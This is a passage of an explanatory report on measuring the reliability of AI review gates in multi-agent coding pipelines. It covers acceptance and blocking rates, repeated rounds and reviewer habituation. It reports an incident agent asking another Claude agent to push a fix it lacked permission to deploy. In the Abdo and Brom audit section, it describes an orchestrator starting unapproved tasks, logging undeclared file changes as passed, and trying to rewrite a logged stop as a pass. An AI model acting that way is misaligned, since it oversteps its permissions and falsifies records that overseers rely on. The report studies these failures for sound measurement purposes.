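# Measuring the reliability of review and approval gates in multi-agent AI coding systems

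## How a review gate between coding agents works

A review gate is a point in software development where a proposed edit to a program must be approved before it becomes part of that program. Traditionally, a colleague of the edit's author read the code and decided whether to approve it. In many teams, AI agents now write the edits and other agents review them. These agents are language models that can read files, run commands and carry a task through many steps. Anthropic's Claude models write about 90% of the code of Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, and *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes how machines also do most of the reading before that code reaches users. A review gate can fail by letting faulty code through or by holding up code that was fine.

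### Changes, merges and tests

A team keeps its program (the codebase) in a repository, which stores every file and the history of every edit. The team builds the software its users run from one version of the files, called the main branch. Authors normally edit a copy of the main branch and submit the differences as a change. On GitHub, a widely used site for hosting code, a change is called a "pull request"; "merge request", "diff" and "patch" mean much the same elsewhere. Merging a change applies it to the main branch, and reverting it undoes it after the merge.

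An automated test is code that runs part of a program and compares the result with the right answer. In an online shop, a unit test might check that one function adds up the prices in a basket correctly, while an end-to-end test uses the whole running shop as a customer would, from basket to confirmation page. The unit test can pass even if the payment form never loads. For that reason, Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, put end-to-end tests first for work by agents. Osmani also recommended property tests, which generate thousands of inputs to find one that breaks a stated rule, such as that an account balance never goes negative, and differential tests, which feed the same inputs to an old and a new version of a system and report any difference. A passing test of any type is evidence only about the behaviour it exercises.

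Continuous integration (CI) runs such tests on a server whenever somebody submits a change. Branch protection rules make the hosting site refuse to merge a change until certain conditions are met, for instance that the tests pass and one reviewer approves. GitHub can count a bot's approval toward the required number, so *ai in the pr review loop*, Anthropic's guide for customers, recommends requiring approval from "code owners", who are responsible for particular files, and making sure that those owners are people. It also recommends cancelling existing approvals whenever the author adds new edits, so that an approval doesn't carry over to code written after it.

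### Authors, reviewers, orchestrators and people

The author agent writes the change, usually at a person's request, and revises it when a reviewer objects. The reviewer agent reads the change and reports findings, each of which is one problem it attributes to the change. Both agents can run on the same model, but they differ in their instructions and their context, which is the text the model is given to work from. A reviewer with a fresh context reads the code without seeing the conversation that led to it.

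Larger systems divide reviews among several agents and add an orchestrator, an agent that starts the others, gathers their findings and turns them into one verdict. At Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, changes often waited hours for a first review, according to its *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). The company then built an AI review system, which sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) summarises. Its orchestrator starts up to seven reviewers for each change. Each reviewer has a narrow assignment, such as security, performance or documentation, and a list of things not to flag. The orchestrator removes duplicate findings, reads the source code to weed out false ones, and then approves the change or sends it back.

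Anthropic also gives its reviewers narrow assignments. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton argued that specialised reviewers do not share blind spots and that one can catch what a mistaken or compromised reviewer misses. The blogger paddo (2026) doubted this in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, because every reviewer in the Claude Code team's process is Claude.

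People still set the rules and decide the cases that the rules send to them. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) explains that Claude Ship, Anthropic's set of three agents for working on submitted changes, can find and fix problems, but branch protection and a policy file in the repository determine whether a change is merged. Anthropic's customer guide describes people's remaining task in the cases they receive as judging whether the change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable.

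### One change through the Claude Code pipeline

In this invented example, an author agent on the Claude Code team has rewritten the code that saves a user's settings. The stages are the ones Wang set out in October 2026.

Before submission, Claude runs the tests, the build (the step that turns source files into a working program) and a linter, a tool that flags suspicious or untidy code. A second agent then reviews the change in a fresh context. If the new code cannot read settings files from an older version, the problem is easiest to catch at this stage. Faults fixed before submission do not appear in the gate's statistics, because no submitted version contains them.

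Once the author agent submits the change, CI repeats the automated checks on several operating systems and confirms that the program still builds and packages correctly. Any failure blocks the merge. Meanwhile, several reviewer agents look for bugs in parallel. One might report that two open windows can overwrite each other's settings, and another might report that an error message is missing when it appears a few lines further down. Verifier agents then vote on each finding, which should keep the first report and discard the second. The system ranks the remaining findings by severity. A separate security review checks the same change for weaknesses an attacker could use. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge.

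The author agent then revises the change and the reviewers check it again. Each pass is a review round, and the rounds do not always converge. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one of the team's changes went through more than fifty rounds overnight. According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author agent to rethink.

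Next, an automated classifier reads the change and determines whether it needs approval from zero, one or two people. The team always requires a person's approval for some parts of the codebase; paddo listed billing, the program's automatic updater and the CI files, and added that an agent's approval never counts as a person's. Our settings change might need one approval, though not necessarily from a second person. The team's stated aim is for most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, and with no increase in reverts or incidents.

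Once the change has its approvals, it enters the merge queue. Other changes have reached the main branch during the review, and one of them may have moved the file that contains the settings. The queue therefore reruns the checks on the latest main branch with the change applied. After the merge, the new code sits behind a flag, a switch that can turn it off without a new release. Anthropic's employees use it first, then users on the latest version, and later those on the slower "stable" version. The author and the on-call engineer watch for problems and can turn off the flag, fix the code or revert the change.

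Wang presented these stages as layers that each catch some problems and miss others, with rollback for whatever gets through. The team's headline result was that the share of merged changes it reverted fell by more than 40% between June and September. Because each layer catches some problems, this fall cannot be credited to the reviewer agents alone.

### Fixed checks and model judgement

A fixed check uses a rule somebody wrote in advance to determine, for example, whether a test passed or whether a file is in the billing folder. It should give the same answer each time it runs on the same code. Flaky tests are an exception because they sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the change, and Osmani warned that they train agents to rerun the test instead of fixing the code. A check can also be consistently wrong, for example when a test has the wrong expected result.

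Model judgement is less stable. A reviewer agent may report a bug on one run and miss it on the next, and its output depends heavily on its settings. Claude Code's review command has an effort level that runs from low to max. Osmani noted that the low setting shows only the findings with the highest confidence, while higher levels add more, including doubtful ones. Teams can also write a file of review instructions that redefines which problems count as important. An error rate for Claude as a reviewer therefore applies only to the model, instructions and effort level that were tested, and a team that changes any of these has to measure the rate again.

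Many gates combine the two. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, the documentation for one of the agents in Claude Ship, describes a policy file whose rules can use plain facts, such as how many lines changed or who submitted the change, and a classifier's assessment of, for example, how risky the change is. The rules cannot use CI results, so the team has to keep its tests as a separate requirement on GitHub.

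### Advice and enforcement

A reviewer's objection stops an action only if some mechanism enforces it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes advisory review, which can record a rejection without blocking the action, from an effective gate, which connects the decision to a point of enforcement.

Anthropic's Code Review product shows how easily an advisory reviewer can be mistaken for a gate. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), which announced the product in March 2026, describes a team of agents that examines every change for bugs. According to the documentation, Anthropic's *Code Review*, the findings neither approve nor block a change. The review appears on GitHub beside the CI results, and its formal outcome is always "neutral", even when it has found a serious bug or crashed. A customer who wants findings to stop a merge has to write a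 rule that fails the change if the review reports any serious ones. On the Claude Code team, by contrast, open findings do block a merge. The same kind of reviewer can therefore be an adviser at one company and a gate at another, so a count of its "rejections" means something different at each.

Claude Approvals goes further by letting Claude post an approving review where the policy allows it. But its check, too, blocks a merge only if the team has made it a required check on GitHub. The documentation lists several ways a change can still merge when nobody but its author has looked at it. The author can count as the one person the policy requires. GitHub can count Claude's approval as the single approval a branch rule requires. And a rule that lets Claude approve does not by itself start a review, so Claude can approve an unreviewed change.

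At Anthropic, new AI reviewers start with an advisory trial period that Clinton called shadow mode. They post comments for human approval until they have earned trust, while the security team tries to slip malicious changes past them. Clinton also described an incident that followed a model upgrade, in which an agent that investigates incidents used Slack to ask another Claude agent to push a fix it had no permission to deploy itself. A human review gate caught the attempt. Clinton concluded that enforcement should restrict what an agent can access and do, rather than rely on its instructions.

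### Three decisions and two kinds of error

For measurement, it helps to group a gate's decisions into three types. A gate accepts a change when it lets it through to the merge, blocks a change when it refuses it or sends it back for revision, and escalates a change when it passes the decision to a person. In the Claude Code pipeline, the gate blocks a change if a test fails or a finding is still open, escalates it if it requires one or two human approvals, and accepts it if the reviews are clean and no human approval is needed.

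Whether a gate's decision is correct depends on whether the change is defective or sound. A change is defective if the gate should refuse it by some stated standard, and sound if the gate should accept it. Comparing the gate's decisions with the actual state of the changes gives a table with four inner cells. The example here uses invented numbers, with 200 changes, 40 of them defective, and no escalations.

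| | Defective changes | Sound changes | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate accepts | 10 (false acceptances) | 144 (correct acceptances) | 154 |
| Gate blocks | 30 (correct blocks) | 16 (false rejections) | 46 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of defective changes that the gate accepts, here 10 out of 40, or 25%. The false rejection rate is the share of sound changes that it rejects, here 16 out of 160, or 10%. Both rates divide by a column total. The false acceptance rate is easily confused with the defect share of the accepted code, which is 10 out of 154, or 6.5%. That share is also useful, but it would fall if the author agent improved, even if the reviewer stayed the same.

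Escalated changes don't fit neatly into the table. An analyst can give them their own row or file each under the verdict the person eventually reached, but the second option measures the gate and the person together. The columns require someone to label every change "sound" or "defective", and every source of such labels (further tests, an expert's opinion, a later revert) is sometimes wrong.

In daily operation, a team sees only the right-hand column of the table, 154 and 46. Filling in the inner cells takes extra work, and in 2026 few teams seem to be doing it. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed every question. In the survey, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders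 say the AI agents that...*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and could benefit if reviewers appear overstretched, so the figures are best treated as a rough guide.

In the same survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges, which suggests that agent review mostly supplements human review for now. But that human review is often shallow. 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. 24% said their organisations track no code review metrics, and only 22% said theirs track escaped defects, the faults that get past every check and reach production.

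## Acceptance rate

The acceptance rate is the number of changes a gate accepts divided by the number it reviews. In the table above, the gate accepted 154 of 200 changes, or 77%. A team already sees both totals in daily operation.

### What to divide by

Suppose a team submits 1,250 changes in a month, of which 250 are exempt from review because they only touch documentation. The gate reviews the other 1,000 and accepts 900 in the first round, so the acceptance rate among eligible changes is 90%. Among all 1,250 changes, it is 72% if the team counts the exempt changes as not accepted and 92% if it counts them as accepted. Dividing by merged changes is even less informative, because the rate is always 100% when an enforced gate lets only accepted changes merge. That denominator is only useful for narrower measures, such as the share of merged changes accepted in the first round.

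Researchers who study public repositories face the same choice. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) started with 11,048 closed changes by coding agents in GitHub projects with at least 500 stars. Of these, 6,774 (61%) had merged. The study then dropped 1,249 changes that no person had commented on. That step alone could put the rate anywhere from 56% to 69%, depending on how many of the dropped changes had merged.

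The acceptance rate also depends on whether changes that are still open are counted. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 changes in which agents tried to make open-source software faster. The projects had merged 625 of them, which is 57% of the 1,105 that had closed but just under 50% of the total. Some changes closed without anyone deciding to reject them, because Cognition's coding agent, Devin, closes its own changes after seven days without activity. Devin's acceptance rate is 30% if those 37 closures count as rejections and 41% if they are excluded.

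A few busy projects can also dominate a pooled rate. In the same data, one Android app merged 95% of its 41 changes, which raised the rate for its category of 277 changes from 47% to 55%. To avoid this, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) calculated each outcome within every repository before combining them.

The numerator needs as much care, because a merge is not always the result of a review. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 57.7% of merged agent changes were merged within six minutes of being created. Those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. According to Qi and colleagues, the person who merged the change was also the one who asked the agent for it in 81% of merged changes from OpenAI's Codex, 84% from Claude Code and 95% from Cursor. Of 306 such merges, 209 happened within an hour, and 97% of those had no human comment.

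In one of these fast merges, the owner of wavesurfer.js, a library that displays audio, accepted a 19-line Codex change after four minutes, although the change did not work. It was meant to store frequency data so that the program would not recompute it on every zoom. But the new code never fills the field it checks, so the program still recomputes the data each time.

These habits distort comparisons between agents. Codex's acceptance rate was 73% and Devin's was 30%, but a bot account submits Devin's changes and someone else has to merge them. The gap therefore reflects who can merge the changes as well as the quality of the code.

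Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, proposed a stricter numerator, in which a change counts as output only once it has passed the team's review, testing, security, deployment and operational gates. The resulting rate measures the whole pipeline, so it is a weak measure of the reviewer in particular.

### The formula behind the rate

Three quantities determine the acceptance rate of a gate that makes every decision itself. Let p be the defect share of the submitted changes, FR the false rejection rate and FA the false acceptance rate. A fraction 1 − p of the changes is sound, and the gate accepts 1 − FR of those. The remaining fraction p is defective, and the gate accepts FA of those. Adding the two groups gives the acceptance rate A:

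A = (1 − p)(1 − FR) + p·FA

In the earlier table, p was 20%, FR 10% and FA 25%. The formula gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.77, which matches the 154 acceptances out of 200.

If 100 of 1,000 submitted changes are defective, a gate with a false rejection rate of 5% and a false acceptance rate of 45% accepts 855 of the 900 sound changes and 45 of the 100 defective ones. It accepts 900 changes in total, and 5% of them are defective. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports similar false rejection and false acceptance rates for a Claude reviewer.

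A gate that ignores the code and accepts 90% of changes at random also accepts 900 changes, of which 810 are sound and 90 are defective. The defective changes make up 10% of those accepted, the same share as with no gate. The table adds two extreme gates with the same acceptance rate.

| Gate | FA | FR | Changes accepted | Defective changes among them | Defect share of accepted changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
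| Makes no errors | 0% | 0% | 900 | 0 | 0% |
| Running example | 45% | 5% | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Accepts 90% at random | 90% | 10% | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| Accepts every defective change | 100% | 11.1% | 900 | 100 | 11.1% |

With p at 10% and A at 90%, the formula reduces to FA = 9 × FR, and any pair of error rates that satisfies this equation produces 900 acceptances. A team therefore can't work out either error rate from A, even if it knows p. Usually it doesn't know p, which leaves one equation with three unknowns.

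When the author agent is good and p is small, the acceptance rate mostly reflects how the gate treats sound changes, although the team installed the gate to stop defective ones. The formula multiplies FA by p, so in this example a gate that went from catching every defective change to catching none would raise A by only 10 points. Rejecting an extra 10% of the sound changes would lower A by 9 points.

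An acceptance rate also does not carry over from one set of changes to another with a different share of defects. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, the Claude reviewer at high effort accepted 58 of 90 changes (64%), in a sample deliberately chosen so that 55 of the 90 were defective. The researchers estimated a defect share of 16.7% for agents' changes to the same project that had already passed the benchmark's original tests. At that share, the same error rates would produce an acceptance rate of 86%. The researchers calculated that 91.2% of the accepted changes would then be sound, compared with 83.3% without a reviewer. If half the submitted changes were defective, only 67.5% of the accepted ones would be sound.

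A rising acceptance rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose the gate in the running example goes from accepting 900 of every 1,000 changes to accepting 925. The author agent may have improved, so that only 5% of its submitted changes are defective, half the previous share. In that case, 2.4% of accepted changes would now be defective. Or the reviewer may have started missing more defects, raising its false acceptance rate from 45% to 70%. Then 7.6% of accepted changes would be defective. Or the reviewer may have raised fewer false objections, lowering its false rejection rate to 2.2%. The defective share of accepted changes would then be almost unchanged at 4.9%.

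Qi and colleagues tested 23 of the rejected changes in their study for which the author had reported a speed measurement, and the claimed improvement fully held up in 6. Of the 30 merged changes they tested, 18 delivered the improvement, 3 fell short of the claim, and 9 showed no significant gain or made the program slower. The researchers picked changes they could build and measure, so 12 failures out of 30 is not an error rate for merged changes in general. But the projects evidently rejected some real improvements and merged some changes that brought none, and an acceptance rate of 57% doesn't show either problem.

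### Acceptance over several rounds

So far we have assumed that each change is reviewed once. In practice, the author agent can resubmit a refused change, so the change may be much more likely to get through eventually than in any one round.

The author agent may resubmit a defective change without repairing it. If each round is an independent draw with a 45% chance of acceptance (FA), the chance of three consecutive refusals is 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 17%, so the change passes within three rounds about 83% of the time. The probability that it passes within n rounds is 1 − (1 − FA)ⁿ, which exceeds 99% after ten rounds. If the reviewer always returns the same verdict on the same code, the probability stays at 45% however many times the agent resubmits.

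The next table applies both assumptions to the 1,000 changes in the running example. The author agent resubmits every refused change without altering it, up to three rounds.

| | Independent verdicts | Identical verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted in the first round | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |
| Accepted within three rounds | 983 of 1,000 (98%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |
| Acceptances per review | 983 of 1,133 (87%) | 900 of 1,200 (75%) |
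| Defect share of accepted changes | 8.5% | 5% |

If verdicts are independent, a team could truthfully report an acceptance rate of 90%, 98% or 87%. Resubmission has also reversed most of the gate's reduction in defects, raising the share of accepted changes that are defective from 5% back towards the 10% in the author agent's original submissions.

There is little evidence on how independent real reviewers' repeated verdicts are, and it differs between reviewers. Shen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 review 20 changes a second time at high effort, and no verdict changed. With so few repeats, the true rate of changed verdicts could be as high as about 16%. A defective change would pass within three rounds 61% of the time if each attempt after a refusal had a 16% chance of acceptance. *VeeReview* (2026), which used a smaller open-weight model as its judge, found much less stability: the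 overall score agreed across three identical runs for only 5 of 19 changes. A score can change without changing the verdict, so this result doesn't directly give the chance of acceptance.

Some defects are also harder to catch than others. If a reviewer always misses the same 45 of the 100 defective changes and always catches the other 55, its false acceptance rate is 45%, and repeated rounds don't increase it. With a mixture of obvious and subtle defects, the rate after repeated rounds will generally be between 45% and 83%.

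Jarmak described the same danger for automated tests that sometimes fail at random. A pipeline that reruns them until they pass, without recording the attempts, accepts changes that passed by luck. Jarmak's remedy was to log every rerun as a new verification of the same version of the code. Similarly, a review gate can store each verdict with the exact version the reviewer read, so that the team can tell whether the code was changed between verdicts or only reviewed again.

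Repairs change the calculation because the next round judges different code. After the first round of the running example, the author agent gets back 55 defective changes and 45 sound ones. Suppose it repairs 44 of the 55 and damages none of the others. After a second round, the gate has accepted about 990 changes, of which 5% are defective. With no repairs and independent verdicts, it would have accepted about 968, of which 7.2% would be defective. The acceptance rates are 99% and 97%, so they hardly distinguish a loop that fixes code from one that resubmits it unchanged until the reviewer accepts it. In both cases, the 45 defective changes that passed the first round remain in the codebase, because they were never sent back for repair.

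Repairs can also introduce faults. One of paddo's changes, to code that handled refunds, went through repeated rounds of review, and each turned up more bugs. Many were real, but paddo suspected some came from the previous round's fixes.

The reviewer can also prolong the process by reporting false findings. *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) compared one round of review with two. The second round raised the average number of findings per item from 9.3 to 15.2, but raised the number of genuine errors found only from 2.64 to 3.03. If any open finding blocks the merge, the extra false findings would keep sound changes from passing.

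The Anthropic change that went through more than fifty review rounds overnight cannot have had an independent 45% chance of acceptance in each round, because the chance of fifty refusals in a row would then be about one in ten trillion. More plausibly, the reviewer kept repeating an objection, or each revision introduced something new to object to. That change adds more than fifty reviews and at most one acceptance to a per-round rate, but counts only once in a per-change rate.

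Even without such extremes, the changes in later rounds differ from those in the first. In the running example, 10% of first-round changes are defective, compared with 55% of those that return for the second round. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found a weak pattern of this kind in public repositories, where unmerged agent changes had gone through about 3% more revisions than merged ones. A reviewer's acceptance rate can therefore fall from one round to the next even if its standards stay the same.

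### Do reviewers become more lenient with experience?

The standards of the people who decide escalated changes may change as they review more. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews of agents' code changes on GitHub, made from early to mid-2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such changes. It ordered the reviews by the reviewer's experience and divided them into ten groups. Approvals rose from 27.9% of reviews in the first group to 42.4% in the last, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%.

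These are shares of reviews, so they can't be compared with the merge rates above. A GitHub review can also end with only comments. The share that did fell from about 61% at the start to 52%, so the rise in approvals came more from a drop in comment-only reviews than from a drop in requests for changes.

The rise of 14.5 points probably overstates how much a typical reviewer changed. As the paper describes the method, reviews are grouped by how many the person had done so far, so the last group includes only the most prolific reviewers. A second analysis avoids this problem by comparing the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews. Approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half, and about 52% of the reviewers became more approving while 28% became less so.

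Yu and colleagues interpret the rise as habituation, meaning that people look less carefully after many uneventful approvals. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and fell most among the reviewers whose approval rate rose most. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which the researchers attribute to longer queues. Alternatively, the later changes may have deserved more approvals because the agents wrote better code or developers gave them more suitable tasks.

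The most informative of the study's checks compared agents' changes with human-written changes in the same repositories. From January, approval of human-written changes fell from 37.8% to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' changes rose from 30.7% to 41.7% in July. That makes a general relaxation of standards unlikely. But the figures would look much the same if agents had improved and people had not, and the paper notes that all four of the agents it analysed individually received updates during 2025.

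The researchers also tried to separate the effect of experience from that of time by fitting a statistical model to each reviewer's record. Experience predicted approval but the calendar date did not, which counts against steadily improving agents as the cause. However, a reviewer's experience grows as time passes, and the median reviewer supplied only 17 reviews, so the models had little data to separate the two effects.

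Among people who had reviewed more than one agent, approval rates rose by similar amounts for Codex, Copilot and Devin, between 8.7 and 9.8 points. This suggests that the reviewers had changed rather than any single agent. However, the comparison includes only 75 reviewer-agent pairs, and the agents could all have improved at once. Among all repeat reviewers, the increases varied more, at 9.1 points for Copilot, 3.8 for Devin and 1.8 for Codex, and only Copilot's was clearly above zero.

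The median size of the changes stayed flat, so reviewers were not simply seeing shorter ones. But size is a poor measure of quality and of how well a task suited the agent.

The decline in comments is weaker evidence of inattention than it first appears, because better code gives reviewers less to comment on. Approvals also normally need fewer comments than objections, so reviewers who approve more are likely to comment less, even if they read just as closely.

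Other research makes the "better-chosen changes" explanation credible. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) suggests that developers learn to prompt agents well and to give them tasks they can handle, so the agents' changes need fewer revisions. The mix of changes that reach a reviewer can also shift. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that the share of agent changes that merged without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026. If teams used to skip review for easy changes and then started to review them, approval rates would rise even if neither the reviewers nor the agents changed.

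Qi and colleagues' results fit habituation somewhat better. Acceptance rose from 31–37% to 70% as an agent built up a track record in a repository. The only clear difference they found between merged and rejected changes, across content, tests and measurements, was that merged changes deleted a larger share of the lines they touched. Familiarity with the agent therefore seems to have mattered more than the code. But acceptance may also have risen because projects learned which tasks to give the agent, or because projects that were disappointed with it stopped using it.

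The increase in approval is well supported, but its cause is unclear. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly, and they acknowledged that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved. A team that sees the same trend in its own gate could give new reviewers a mix of old and recent changes, with the dates and earlier verdicts removed. If the new reviewers approve old and recent changes equally often, better code is unlikely to explain the rise.

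## Blocking rate and the findings behind it

The blocking rate is the share of reviewed changes that a gate refuses or sends back. If the gate never escalates, the blocking rate is 100% minus the acceptance rate, and it is equally ambiguous. But a block normally comes with findings, and people can check whether the findings are true.

### Counting changes, rounds or findings

Suppose a team submits 100 changes in a month. The gate accepts 80 in the first round and another 15 in the second, after a revision. The author agent submits each of the last five changes five times, fails every time and gives up. The gate has then completed 135 reviews and blocked a change in 40 of them, or about 30%. It blocked 20% of the changes at least once and 5% permanently. If the reviewer reported 400 findings in those reviews and 60 were serious enough to block, the blocking rate per finding is 15%.

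Company reports can mix counts of findings with counts of blocked changes. In *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI*, Reimann reports that the company's AI reviewer flagged close to 230,000 violations of its engineering standards in four months and withheld approval over almost 16,000 of them. That is a blocking rate of about 7% per finding. The post's opening, however, gives 16,000 as the number of blocked merges. One change can violate several standards, so the number of blocked changes is probably lower.

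### Severity thresholds

Most gates block only on findings above a certain severity. Cloudflare labels a finding "critical" if it would cause an outage or an attacker could exploit it. A "warning" is a measurable regression or a concrete risk, and a "suggestion" is an improvement worth considering. Any critical finding blocks the merge. Several warnings that suggest a pattern of risk make the system revoke its earlier approval, but a single warning in an otherwise clean change does not.

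The blocking rate depends heavily on the threshold. For one month in spring 2026, Cloudflare's counts for its individual reviewers add up to about 145,000 findings, of which 5% were critical, 40% warnings and 55% suggestions. If every warning also blocked, the blocking rate per finding would rise from 5% to 45% with the same code and the same reviewers. The rate per change could also be much higher than 5%, even if only critical findings blocked. If each of the 7,425 critical findings fell on a different change, they would affect 15% of the 48,095 changes reviewed.

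Thresholds also change with policy. Reimann explains that a new standard at Cloudflare produces only comments until somebody promotes it from "approved" to "enforced", after which it can block a change. The blocking rate can then jump even if nobody writes worse code. Anthropic's Code Review labels findings "Important", "Nit" or "Pre-existing" (for bugs that predate the change). By default, a violation of the project's general instructions to Claude is a Nit, but a team can make it Important. Two teams with the same reviewer can therefore have very different blocking rates.

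### High rates and rates near zero

In the example from the previous section, the gate blocks 100 of 1,000 changes, 55 of them defective and 45 sound. The next table shows three ways the number of blocked changes could double.

| What happened | Defective changes submitted | Defective among those blocked | Sound among those blocked | Defect share of accepted changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 55 | 45 | 5% |
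| Author agent got worse | 300 | 165 | 35 | 16.9% |
| Reviewer became stricter | 100 | 90 | 110 | 1.3% |
| Reviewer raised more false objections | 100 | 55 | 145 | 5.6% |

The blocking rate is 20% in each of the last three rows, but the accepted code is much worse in the first of them and much better in the second of them. A team can narrow down the cause by having someone check a sample of blocked changes. If most are defective, as in the second row, the author agent needs attention. If most are sound, it is less clear what needs to change, because the stricter reviewer blocks more sound changes than defective ones but lets through only 10 defective changes instead of 45.

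Counting overrides takes less work but gives weaker evidence of wrong blocks. Cloudflare's engineers can force an approval by commenting "break glass", and they did so on 288 changes, or 0.6% of the total. The override rate should be calculated over blocked changes only, since no others can be wrongly blocked. If the gate had blocked 2,000 changes, 288 overrides would be 14% of them. Engineers may also use the command for an urgent fix or during an outage, without disputing any finding.

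A blocking rate near zero can mean that the submitted work was clean or that the gate did nothing. When a review by Anthropic's tool crashes or times out, it posts no findings and doesn't retry on its own. The tool also skips reviews once a customer reaches its monthly spending cap. A team that counts blocking findings per submitted change would record the changes in all these cases as clean. The denominator should include only completed reviews, with failed and skipped ones reported separately.

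### An audit of a gated workflow

*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, November 2026) is an unusually detailed audit of a gate that blocked often. Abdo and Brom examined the logs of a workflow that they had designed for Claude Code and used themselves. The audit covered nine features in seven projects, including a numerical solver, Python programs, two technical books and the paper itself. Before doing the work, the agent writes a specification, a plan and a list of tasks. A reviewer agent checks each of these documents against a fixed list of defects, so most of what it judged was planning rather than code. It rates its findings as blocking, serious or observations.

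Reviewer reports survive for 20 artefacts from four projects. For 15 of the 20 (75%), the first review raised at least one blocking finding. Across all 111 reports, 75 of the 508 findings (15%) were blocking. Only five reports contained no findings, although the reviewer's instructions state that this should be the usual result.

Abdo and Brom had no independent labels, so they could not determine how many of the findings were real defects. The reviewer's most common reasons for blocking were technical claims with no entry in the specification's evidence table (15 times), subjective acceptance criteria (11 times), and tests that could not run as written (9 times). A test that cannot run is a real obstacle, but a claim missing from the table may still be true, which suggests that a strict checklist explains part of the blocking rate.

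The workflow called for one review per artefact, but the orchestrator often requested more. In the three projects with transcripts, 30 repeat reviews followed a report with no blocking findings, and the reviewer raised a blocking finding in six of them. The artefacts had changed between reviews, so the revisions may have introduced these problems, or the reviewer may have missed them earlier. The reviews were also not fully independent, because the orchestrator added text of its own to 39 of 81 recorded requests, such as claims that it had fixed earlier findings.

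In one case, a valid objection fell below the severity threshold for blocking work. The orchestrator had asked the authors whether to replace the figures in a book chapter, took an ambiguous reply as consent, and added four tasks to the approved list. The reviewer reported that nobody had approved the tasks, but rated the problem serious rather than blocking. Within two minutes, the orchestrator edited the tasks and started them without asking. The authors later ordered it to undo the replacement. This case does not count as a block in the blocking rate, although the reviewer had found the problem.

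### When the controller keeps its own records

The same workflow has a second control, which checks for unexpected file changes. After each group of tasks, which the workflow calls a block, the orchestrator lists the files in the project folder with their sizes and modification times and compares this list with one from the start of the round. If a file has changed and no task declared it, the orchestrator is supposed to stop. Abdo and Brom call this a "block check".

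The orchestrator flagged 11 of 247 checks (4.5%) and stopped work in four (1.6%). Six of the 11 flags came from a cloud storage program that was synchronising the folder, and three came from changes the orchestrator had made, mostly at the authors' request. The agent that carried out the tasks caused one flag, when it ran an extra syntax check that left files behind. That flag led to one of the four stops, and the storage program caused the other three.

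These figures understate how often undeclared changes occurred. The orchestrator ran each check, judged the result and wrote the log, so it could lower the count at any of those steps:

- It logged some checks as passed even though it had changed files outside any task.
- At least three times, it made a new starting list that already included such changes, so later comparisons could not reveal them.
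- Once it logged a stop and, seconds later, ran a script to rewrite the entry as a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the stop remained in the log, but the orchestrator carried on with the work anyway.

Each unrecorded case leaves the total at 247 but lowers the number flagged. If the script had worked, the log would show 10 flags instead of 11. Nobody can recompute the individual checks, because the workflow saved file lists only for whole rounds. Abdo and Brom did not count the further cases, partly because it is debatable whether a change they had authorised themselves counts as undeclared. They suggested having ordinary software compare the files and enforce the stop, but have not tested this.

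*TheBotCompany* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent plans a milestone, a second manages the work, and a third, called Apollo, passes or fails the result. A conventional program reads Apollo's verdict and enforces it, so the agents cannot simply continue after a failure. Rejection rates differed widely across the four projects the researchers ran.

| Project | Standard for success | Verdicts | Rejected |
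|---|---|---|---|
| Database engine | Correct answers to a standard set of queries | 4 | 0% |
| Python interpreter | Tests on an online judging site | 27 | 0% |
| Processor simulator | Limits on timing error | 19 | 5.3% |
| LaTeX compiler | Visual similarity to another compiler's output | 97 | 18.6% |

Lyu and colleagues attribute the two zeros to exact acceptance criteria, which left Apollo to confirm work that already passed. This is plausible because agents that can run the acceptance tests will usually fix failures before they submit. But the samples are small. A gate with a 10% chance of rejecting each milestone would still pass 27 in a row about 6% of the time.

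A rejection rate of 0% also does not mean that every accepted milestone was sound. The researchers' list of failures includes a completed milestone in the Python interpreter project that broke something that had worked before. In the LaTeX project, a milestone passed Apollo's unit tests even though it reduced the similarity score from 97.88% to 97.51%. The planning agent noticed the drop afterwards and scheduled a revert.

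### Five measures of findings

A team has to look at the findings to judge whether blocks are justified. Suppose a reviewer posts 200 findings on 100 changes, each of which contains one known defect. 150 of the findings are correct, and 30 of those identify the known defect in 30 different changes. Another 20 of the correct findings are too trivial to be worth reading.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
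|---|---|---|
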